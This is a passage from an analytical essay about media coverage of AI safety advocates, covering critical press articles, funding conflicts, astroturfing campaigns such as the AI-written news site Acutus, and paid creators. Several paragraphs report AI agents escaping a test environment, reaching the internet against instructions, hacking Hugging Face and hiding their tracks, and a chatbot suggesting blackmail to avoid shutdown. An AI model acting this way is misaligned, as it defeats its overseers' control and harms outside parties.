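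*The Framers and the Framed* complained that people arguing about the Times article were conflating several questions, including whether the paper should have revealed Alexander's real name. He had deleted his blog in June 2020 because the Times planned to print the name, and more than 7,500 people signed a petition asking it not to. According to Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, anyone could already find the name through Google, but the Times had recently granted anonymity to others in roughly similar situations. Alexander had published the name himself by the time the article appeared.

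The article may also have misrepresented Alexander's views. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", and in the same sentence described Murray as having proposed a link between race and IQ. But the blog post in question was about poverty, and in it Alexander had agreed with Murray that many poor workers could not realistically retrain for better jobs and that a guaranteed income would help them more. In his *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander also objected that the newspaper had tied him to right-wing figures such as Peter Thiel through chains of acquaintances.

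The sentence about Murray fails the quotation test more clearly than anything else in the five cases. Each part of it is true, but a reader will naturally draw a false conclusion about what the post said. The Times did not correct it. In the article's defence, Alexander had discussed claims about race and intelligence elsewhere. David Mathers, commenting on *Human biodiversity part 4 Astral Codex Ten*, a post about that history, argued that the article gave readers no misleading impression of Alexander, whether or not its methods were fair. If Mathers is right, Metz should have cited the posts that supported the impression instead of one that didn't.

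Not all of Metz's critics wanted him to drop the subject. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) called the article a mess that relied on implication, but said that far-right sympathies among technology magnates deserved a serious story. *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* disputed even that, noting that the industry's leaders had supported Black Lives Matter and banned Donald Trump from their platforms. In March 2024 Metz gave an interview to Zack M. Davis, who published it as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Davis warned him at the start that the questions would be critical. Metz went ahead, which is some evidence that he had not knowingly misled people, since he would otherwise have had good reason to decline.

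### Money and associations

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the fellows. Critics told Bordelon that this network was making lawmakers worry about an AI apocalypse and give less attention to more immediate problems. Some of its members favoured requiring licences for the most powerful models, which the critics thought would protect the leading companies from competition.

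The funding and the ties that made it look bad were both real. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Even some effective altruists who disliked the article thought it was reasonable to raise these conflicts of interest.

The article did not establish that the fellows did their funder's bidding. An example of a fellow changing the text of a bill would have made the case much stronger. Horizon denied having a policy agenda. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that licensing would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Bordelon printed his argument but followed it with experts who disagreed, and gave readers little help in deciding who was right. The headline said the network "took over Washington",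 a strong claim to make about a few temporary staff.

This is adversarial reporting with an inflated headline, but it does not show bad faith. That December, Bordelon also reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for a different group of AI fellows in Congress, so he was not looking at only one side's money.

The Guardian's June 2024 story relied more on association. Its headline was "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its money back". The group, a nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the rationalist forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. FTX's bankruptcy administrators were demanding almost $5 million, which they alleged had helped to buy the venue. Lighthaven had just hosted Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The speakers included Richard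 Hanania, who had admitted writing for white-supremacist websites under a pseudonym when he was younger, and others whom the Guardian linked to eugenics or scientific racism.

The demand for the money and the presence of the speakers were both newsworthy. But the headline could easily lead readers to think that Bankman-Fried paid for racism. FTX collapsed in November 2022, about ten months before the first Manifest, and people from the prediction-market site Manifold, not Lightcone, invited the speakers. One of them, Austin Chen, publicly defended the invitations, saying in effect that the organisers had picked people for being interesting. Some effective altruists disagreed and said such guests drove others away. So the article described a real problem that the community itself was arguing about.

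The Guardian's report had very little to do with AI safety, however. Hanania is linked to a proposed AI law only through the conference, its venue, the nonprofit that owns the venue and the movement the nonprofit belongs to. Each further link makes the association weaker evidence about the people at the other end. The Guardian did not misquote anyone to make the connection, so I consider its emphasis unfair but not in bad faith.

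### "Grifters"

In 2025 the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "anti-AI grifters" in her newsletter. The publicist for their book had invited her to an event in Los Angeles, then withdrawn the invitation because, by her account, her reporting on technology billionaires had angered the organisers. *I Hate Journalism's Culture Of Casual Calumny*, an essay attacking the newsletter, does not dispute any of this. It calls the organisers' behaviour "very silly" and says Lorenz had every right to publicise it. It objects that, instead of just telling the story, she took every swipe she could at Yudkowsky and Soares.

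A grifter says things for gain without believing them, so the accusation needs evidence of insincerity. Losing an invitation doesn't show that. The New Statesman (2025) ridiculed the book and its authors at least as harshly, yet described Yudkowsky as "very serious" in thinking that AI will kill everyone. Lorenz also called the book "widely-panned". The New Statesman did pan it, but other reviewers were kinder, and it became a New York Times bestseller.

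Lorenz was open about her grievance and admitted that she rarely covered the nuances of the AI industry, so readers could discount her opinion. Her newsletter was unfair to the authors, but it passes the four tests, and the organisers had given her the story.

### What remains when the unfair parts are gone

The critics' better arguments do not depend on any of these mistakes, and one of them concerns the small number of donors. A senator's aide who consults a researcher, a campaigner and a fellow may think they are three independent sources when the same foundation supports them all. The number of organisations issuing a warning is therefore a poor measure of how many people have reached it independently. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argued that a technology elite with enormous power to shape the conversation was amplifying the talk of doom,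 and that effective altruism motivated some of its members. Concentrated funding doesn't make a warning false, however, and Geoffrey Hinton, whom the essay names among the worried, did not need a grant to become famous.

Insularity makes this worse. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had "clearly been heavily influenced" by ideas from the forum. Habryka meant this as a sign of success, but a critic can take it as evidence that the people building AI, the people warning about it and some of the people funding the warnings learned to think about AI on the same forum and may share its mistakes. Advocates can point to worried outsiders. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, mentions independent academics, the UK's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey,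 though, was warning about risks to the banking system, not human extinction.

The arguments for AI risk are also hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text that a critic could respond to. They have an obvious interest, since critics say the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world, and they declare this in their first line. But a disinterested critic could make the same complaint. If a well-behaved AI may be hiding its intentions and a badly behaved one confirms the fear, it is fair to ask what observation would count against the theory.

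Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, made a similar point after two Anthropic researchers spoke out in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Jones asked how this would happen and where the figure came from. These are good questions, because a percentage sounds calculated even when it only reflects how worried someone is. Jones went too far in saying that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. By then AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research, although that is not yet the runaway process that Hubinger fears.

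Advocates have some evidence for their long-standing prediction that capable AI systems would disobey instructions and hide it. Phillips describes how OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet against explicit instructions, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that some of their models had escaped too. These cases should count in the advocates' favour, but they support the early steps of the argument much better than the last step, that everybody dies.

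Finally, critics complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already harming. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) contends that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. If so, exaggerated warnings help cause present harms as well as distract from them. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse misdirects opposition and regulation. A legislator who spends a year on superintelligence may have no time for surveillance or for the low-paid workers who label training data. Bender and Hanna's *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) deplored Senator Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism" when he hosted a panel on existential risk.

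All this assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the others. Sometimes it does, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. But a law requiring companies to test their models and report accidents could help with both kinds of harm. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* concludes that the quarrel hides a more important division, between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more humane.

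### Are reporters too easy on the advocates?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks that the press has mostly erred by amplifying fears about AI, rather than by being hostile to people who raise them. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalls Time's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and a headline about evil robots rising up "Like the Terminator!" In a study of British coverage from early that year, only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI. Frightening articles also attracted readers. A Guardian writer said that his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases, and an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

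She mainly criticizes reporters for repeating these warnings without saying where they came from. They rarely mentioned the rationalists, effective altruism or donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. She argues that when the Future of Life Institute lobbied for strict rules, reporters should have added that it had received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She wants them to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She also wants them to stop presenting AI as a choice between utopia and apocalypse, stop writing as if it had human motives, and give more space to balanced voices with evidence. Her criticism has since become more specific in the dispute over reporters whose jobs the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism helps to fund.

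These are sensible questions, and reporters should ask them of everyone. The press has probably been too credulous towards the industry as well, since Nielsen found that it relies heavily on companies as sources. Both habits make sense if busy reporters tend to print whatever a confident, available expert says. Jones, who has no sympathy for the industry, likewise complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers" about extinction.

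Weiss-Blatt is less careful when she describes the advocates. She writes that AI optimists build while doomsayers try to stop them "by any means necessary", which is untrue of the many groups that reject lawbreaking. She also says that the validity of the advocates' claims "hardly matters" any more, because the story has taken over. For a reader deciding whether to support a law, whether the claims are valid matters more than who funded them, because funding is only a reason to check them.

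### Extinction as a sales pitch

Many critics on the left think that warnings of extinction are good for the AI business. They call such warnings "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The idea has also spread beyond the left. Serazio (2026) made the case in Fortune, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Ball called extinction a story imposed by the industry in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. The argument was around well before the current alarm. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* said "The paranoia is the marketing", and quoted Brian Merchant's argument that OpenAI did not need to worry about scaring customers, because frightening power was what it was selling.

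Two essays that Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, published a day apart in September 2026 set out the dispute. In the first, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British writer Richard Seymour asks why a company would let its staff say that its product might kill everyone. He answers that a machine powerful enough to do that is also worth an enormous investment. The danger even becomes a reason to build it, he argues, because if superintelligence is coming anyway, conscientious people had better build it before worse people do. He notes that such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind.

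Seymour also thinks the fear rests on a confusion about goals. Engineers train a language model to reduce the gap between its predictions and the right answers, and people may call that its "goal" as shorthand. But in his view the model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. He says people who argue that AI could cause human extinction mistake this shorthand for a real goal inside the machine, one that leads it to preserve itself, gather resources and deceive people.

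Leigh Phillips replied the next day. He concedes that the suspicion is understandable after the hype about cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, and after false alarms such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create black holes that swallowed the Earth. But past false alarms do not mean that the danger is never real. Phillips concludes that people should look at the evidence, such as the escaped agents, and not dismiss a warning because someone might profit from it. He adds that AI could be far more dangerous than the critics allow even if extinction is not especially plausible. Another writer on the left, Futrelle (2026), concludes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively.

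Phillips makes the stronger argument about evidence. Seymour's point about goals closely resembles one that Chorost made in Slate ten years earlier, and Conn's answer still works. A thermostat turns on the heating without wanting anything. Whether OpenAI's agents had an inner purpose made little difference to Hugging Face. A seller's motive also doesn't determine whether a product is dangerous, since dynamite explodes even though a dynamite salesman has reason to exaggerate its power.

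Seymour makes a stronger case about the effects of the warnings. Phillips quotes him as calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" in a post on X, but his essay is more careful and accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Sincere warnings can still work as advertising, and Landau-Taylor's account of the early days of DeepMind and OpenAI suggests that they sometimes have. But nobody has shown how much of the money now going into AI depends on fear of it, since companies can also point to products that over a billion people use.

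The charge that AI safety warnings are marketing fits some speakers much better than others. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says that the people warning most loudly about AI are building it. That is true of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, but PauseAI has no AI to sell. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". His resignation doesn't prove him right, but it makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company.

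The charge that AI safety advocates promote AI also conflicts with the "Luddite" label. Accelerationists call the advocates enemies of the technology, while Seymour and others, including Merchant, who happily calls himself a Luddite, treat them as its promoters. Each charge may be true of different people, but one person can hardly be guilty of both, except by advertising AI while trying to restrain it. Answering one charge also tends to invite the other. When Russell and Tegmark answered the Luddite Award by pointing to the billion dollars going into OpenAI, they gave Seymour's side a good example. An advocate who demands a ban on AI to prove he isn't selling it will sound like a Luddite to Andreessen.

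## Who organises media campaigns for and against AI safety advocates?

Named writers at known outlets wrote the hostile articles described in the previous section, but some newer attacks on AI safety advocates come from organised campaigns whose backers are harder to identify. Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes most AI safety rules. Contractors for it and for its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, have used a fake news site and fake social media accounts. Supporters of AI safety pay real people to talk about AI, including reporters and YouTube presenters, whose audiences have not always known about the payments.

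### A reporter who did not exist

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, who said he was writing for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston explained that the email looked odd because it gave the full headline in advance, used loaded framing and offered only a written interview. He could find no journalist of that name connected to Acutus. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified the email as entirely machine-written.

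Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. It described its work as "independent reporting". Johnston ran every article through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and only three articles as human-written. Detectors can be wrong, but Johnston also had the site's code, which its operators had left where any visitor could read it.

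The code described an internal page for producing articles. An operator entered background information for the AI and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer", then pressed a button marked "Generate Story Draft". More AI software reviewed the draft and flagged problems for the operator to resolve. According to the site's database, which was also open to anyone, operators typically took 44 seconds to get from the first problem to the last and published about ten seconds later. For 42 of the 94 articles, the software's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

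"Michael Chen" was therefore almost certainly a program for collecting quotations. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, appears to have answered it in good faith. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he took to be the work of "a number of independent journalists". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an earlier email, sent in February, in which Chen asked about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

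Acutus was most aggressive towards John Sherman, the podcast host who had talked about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman also runs a separate video production firm. Acutus published the names of the firm's clients and reported asking each of them whether they knew about his remarks and would go on working with him. None would comment, though one "privately indicated" that it no longer used the firm. Acutus also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit, and wrote that she "did not denounce the calls for violence". Sherman's remarks were a legitimate subject for a story, but asking all his clients whether they will keep paying him threatens his income, whatever it adds to the article. The clients presumably thought a journalist was asking.

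Acutus fails the false-identity test more plainly than any other case so far. A reader commenting on Johnston's article also wrote that Acutus had "smeared PauseAI" and ignored a list of factual mistakes, but did not say what they were. At a minimum, Acutus should have told the people it approached that they were writing to software, and told its readers which paying clients had an interest in the articles.

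Few people seem to have read Acutus. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and another commenter called the operation deceptive but "largely inconsequential". Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers and invited AI companies' crawlers to read them, so its claims could in principle have reached people through a chatbot, though nobody has shown that they did. The site was still online in August but had published nothing since Johnston exposed it, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

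### Who was behind Acutus?

Johnston's investigation began with Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Hynes had written or shared two of the four posts on X. Acutus had quoted him as an expert, and its articles often suited his clients. In January 2026, for example, Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who negotiate drug prices, ten days before President Trump signed a law restricting them. The drug manufacturers' lobby, a listed Novus client, had campaigned for that law.

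Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, is on the same list. Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. About 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI, and they tended to make the same arguments as the super PAC.

This is decent circumstantial evidence that Novus was involved in Acutus. It is much weaker evidence that Leading the Future was involved, because a client list does not show what work the client ordered. Johnston prefaced his conclusion with "If I'm right", although his headline was bolder. PauseAI went further and wrote that AI companies now seemed to be using their own models to smear their critics. Futurism was more careful and called the connection "not a smoking gun".

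The super PAC Leading the Future then partly confirmed the link. In a statement reproduced by the newsletter Obsolete, it said that it had not known about Acutus before the article and did not use it, but that apparently "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had stopped working with the vendor. The statement did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used Acutus for.

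The super PAC may be telling the truth about what it knew, since political campaigns hire contractors who hire other contractors. Invoices or emails could show whether it is, but neither side has published any. No one has produced evidence that OpenAI, as a company, had any part in Acutus.

### Build American AI's supporters, influencers and fake accounts

Build American AI is an American nonprofit that can campaign on political issues without naming its donors. By the end of 2025 it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, roughly a dollar for each supporter it claimed.

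Astroturfing is disguising a paid campaign as independent opinion or grassroots support. This campaign is a mild example, because the supporters seem to be real people and buying a mailing list is normal in politics. But some of them may not have known what they were joining, since one advertisement said "Congress must act now", which sounds like a demand for regulation. Transformer also criticised Public First Action, a group on the other side that says it is fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

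The nonprofit also paid social media influencers. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency, SM4, was offering influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. She learned of this when she was offered the work herself. Lorenz had called Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "grifters" the year before, so it is hard to dismiss her report as the work of an ally of the AI safety movement. Suggested topics included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, added in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) that the agency wanted "left-of-center" creators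 and that the posts did not disclose the sponsor.

These videos promoted a policy rather than attacking AI safety advocates directly, though the fear of falling behind China is one of the main arguments against the rules that advocates want. Viewers needed to hear in the video itself that Build American AI had paid for it. American rules on paid endorsements were written mainly for people selling products and cover political opinions only patchily. Even when an advertisement names its sponsor, voters may not know the sponsor's aims. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement praising a Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another promoting a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

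In June, Lorenz and the Midas Project connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked the advocates, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The account also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling systems. People associated with the super PAC had blamed the attack on language like this.

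The Tech Oversight Project, an opponent of the super PAC Leading the Future, wrote in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that almost everyone promoting the accounts' material was affiliated with the super PAC. It named Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* separately reports that Build American AI admitted an "outside vendor" had run several of the anonymous accounts.

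The admission makes the evidence stronger here than in the Acutus case, where the vendor's role is still unclear. It does not show who approved the posts, and the one about dryer lint may have been a joke. Still, a campaigner who writes posts as a fake extremist is fabricating evidence against his opponents. Disclosure could hardly have fixed this, because readers would not have believed that an account labelled "paid for by Build American AI" belonged to a doomer.

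### How close is OpenAI to the campaign?

A spokesperson for OpenAI told Lorenz that the company had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money or other support. In a longer statement on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that Greg and Anna Brockman had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct the super PAC or have "visibility into their operations". Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also said it had not donated to any super PAC.

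Outsiders can check that assurance because super PACs have to report their donors, but they cannot check who funds Build American AI. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, contradicted OpenAI. On 3 May he had texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with the two men who run Leading the Future and not with him. A spokesman for the super PAC replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

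Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Greg Brockman, whose money went to the super PAC that funds Leamer's group. That would reconcile most of the statements, but it would not account for Leamer's remark that funders have a say, which implies more influence than a donor acting privately would necessarily have.

OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, is another connection to the super PAC. The company accepts that people setting it up consulted him but says he has no current involvement. Lehane has told reporters that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics". Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by Obsolete, said the distinction has had little effect in Washington, where congressional staff routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants. His account is evidence of how the super PAC looks to the people it lobbies, not that OpenAI controls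 it. Leading the Future is accurately described as a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, but Johnston's headline overstates the connection by calling it "OpenAI's super PAC".

OpenAI's role was much more direct in 2025, when it sent legal demands to several nonprofits that had criticised it, among them Encode and the Midas Project. The demands included subpoenas, which OpenAI issued in its court case with Elon Musk to seek information about the groups' funding and any links to Musk. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since Musk was suing it and owned a competitor. But a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer such a demand even if it has nothing to hide. Build American AI's critics have no comparable way to make it name its donors.

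### The reporters whom AI safety donors help to pay

NBC News first reported those legal demands in October 2025. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI complained to NBC about the reporter's pay coming from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, not about the facts. The Tarbell Center places mostly early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months to cover AI, and has supported work at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on AI risk, and the Future of Life Institute, which NBC's story mentioned. After the complaint, NBC quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

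Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates the centre's funding from what its fellows write, and that the newsrooms alone decide what to cover. People at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company confirmed that their own editors supervise the fellows. Crosson also accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. OpenAI declined to comment.

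He has a point about the legal demands, which were real no matter who paid the reporter. But a firewall protects a story from interference only after someone has decided to pay for an AI reporter. A foundation that worries about AI can therefore get more coverage of the subject without contacting an editor. Tani found that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, including some stories that were positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic, but he thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters from an outside organisation with a point of view. He told readers that Semafor, where he works, had itself taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

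NBC should have disclosed the funding from the start. A donor to the reporter's programme was also a subject of the story, and readers had no way of knowing it. This was concealed funding by the standard in the first section, though nothing suggests that the reporter misled anyone about the facts. NBC fixed the omission after OpenAI pointed it out, but a dated note saying that editors had added the disclosure after publication would have been better than adding it quietly.

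Other publishers also have ties to the companies they cover. The Washington Post, for instance, has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in brackets next to a mention of Altman in an article on AI safety influencers. A similar disclosure would have been about enough for the NBC story.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that Americans do not distrust AI of their own accord (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a network of effective altruist billionaires whose "propaganda money" had paid for a global publicity campaign. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that donors had spent $1 billion, and on polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought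 AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Weiss-Blatt's research shows that a handful of donors support many organisations, and she describes the result as a "top down" movement. But her map contains hundreds of entries, including university laboratories and blogs, and much of the money was not spent on reaching the public. Some of it paid for technical research, including at OpenAI and Anthropic. The polling gap between China and the United States is even weaker evidence, because the countries differ in many ways that could affect how people see AI, from press freedom to recent economic growth. To show that donors caused the gap, Sacks would need evidence such as a fall in American confidence that followed their spending, or more fear in the places their campaigns reached.

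Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a simpler objection. He told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, supports his point. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports the foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI. If donors did fund a campaign to frighten people about extinction, it had little effect. However, Seismic has its own reasons to think the public needs more persuading, and a campaign about extinction could still make people uneasy about AI in general.

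The sums cited have since grown. Bubbles, a link-sharing site, quoted a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The report put spending by a network centred on Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. Coefficient Giving also funds a lot of global health work, so such a total is useful for measuring "doomer" funding only if it separates AI spending from health spending. The Post also quoted Leamer, who has experience with organised campaigns himself, complaining of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

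### The AI safety side's paid creators

Some donors who worry about AI now pay to reach ordinary viewers, as Sacks said they did, though on a much smaller scale. ControlAI, the British lobbying group, sponsors videos by established YouTube presenters. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 together had just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration reached 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow reached 1.8 million.

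The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme on which it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they made dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. The fellowship set the creators' subject but apparently not their conclusions, so it was a looser arrangement than paying $5,000 for a video with a set message. The money can still affect what viewers see, because a presenter who used to talk about romance novels might not otherwise have spent two months on AI.

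A paid presenter need not agree with the sponsor. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone, and he has interviewed critics of the industry's hype without sponsorship. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, discussed the strategy openly with the reporter, but most of the 1.8 million viewers will never read the article. They need to see the sponsor's name in the video. Frame's fellows should likewise mention the fellowship in the posts that count towards the 60%.

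Disclosure does not make a video accurate. Drew Spartz, who runs a popular YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said the video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep inside Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but viewers could easily get an exaggerated idea of the experiment's main finding.

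### Who drove the backlash of September 2026?

Criticism of the advocates surged on X after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts pushing the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, each of which became much more common immediately after the resignation. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, or argued that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation. Johnston concluded that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had generated or spread much of the material. The group included Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz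 and the *All-In* podcast.

The study is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome joined heavily in the criticism, but poor evidence that they organised all of it. It found critics by searching for hostile phrases and chose accounts with the help of AI tools, so its sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all the criticism came from the industry. The simultaneous rise could also have happened without coordination, since Coxon's announcement had been viewed more than 170 million times and many people would have reacted at once. Some of the busiest critics, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties. A few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as hype. Johnston also counts the argument about liability law as an "attack" alongside the insults, although it is an ordinary policy position.

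Johnston is also a party to the dispute. OpenAI sent a legal demand to the organisation he runs, and he has written that an anonymous account connected with the same political network targeted him. This is a reason to check his work, much of which rests on public posts and code that others can inspect. A reader of his Acutus article reasonably suggested that Model Republic, where he publishes, should disclose its funders.

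Most of the accounts in the study needed no disclosure, because it is widely known that Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and that the White House speaks for the president. Paid posts by apparently independent people do need disclosure, and Model Republic found signs of such posts two months later. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell traced links that more than 80 influencers had posted on X. The links passed through a tracking address before reaching the promoted article, and many carried a label naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm. Under its 2023 terms, the firm paid creators for results such as clicks or sign-ups.

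At least two dozen of these campaigns concerned AI. Some promoted attacks on "AI doomers", and others defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious or pro-safety. Most posts did not indicate that anyone had paid for them. One was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

Dowdell had the tracking links and the firm's old terms but no record of payments, so he wrote that the influencers had "likely" received money. The headline of Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, omitted the "likely". Urban Legend declined to comment, and most of the links do not identify the client. One of the most common themes in the posts was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", so whoever paid for those posts was attacking OpenAI as well as its critics.

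## What do experiments show about attacks on a speaker's credibility?

Psychologists have tested attacks similar to those on AI safety advocates, but the targets were almost always scientists, environmentalists or protesters for other causes. The results suggest that questioning a speaker's honesty or motives does far more damage than calling the speaker incompetent. Bad publicity may help people who are unknown, at least when they are selling a book.

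### Corrupt or incompetent?

An ad hominem attack targets the person making a claim instead of the evidence for it. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared several such attacks with criticism of the evidence. In the study, 439 American college students read a list of scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The topics were fictitious or obscure, so few students would already have had an opinion. For example, a Dr Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Of the twelve claims relevant to the comparison, six appeared alone and six each came with one sentence of criticism.

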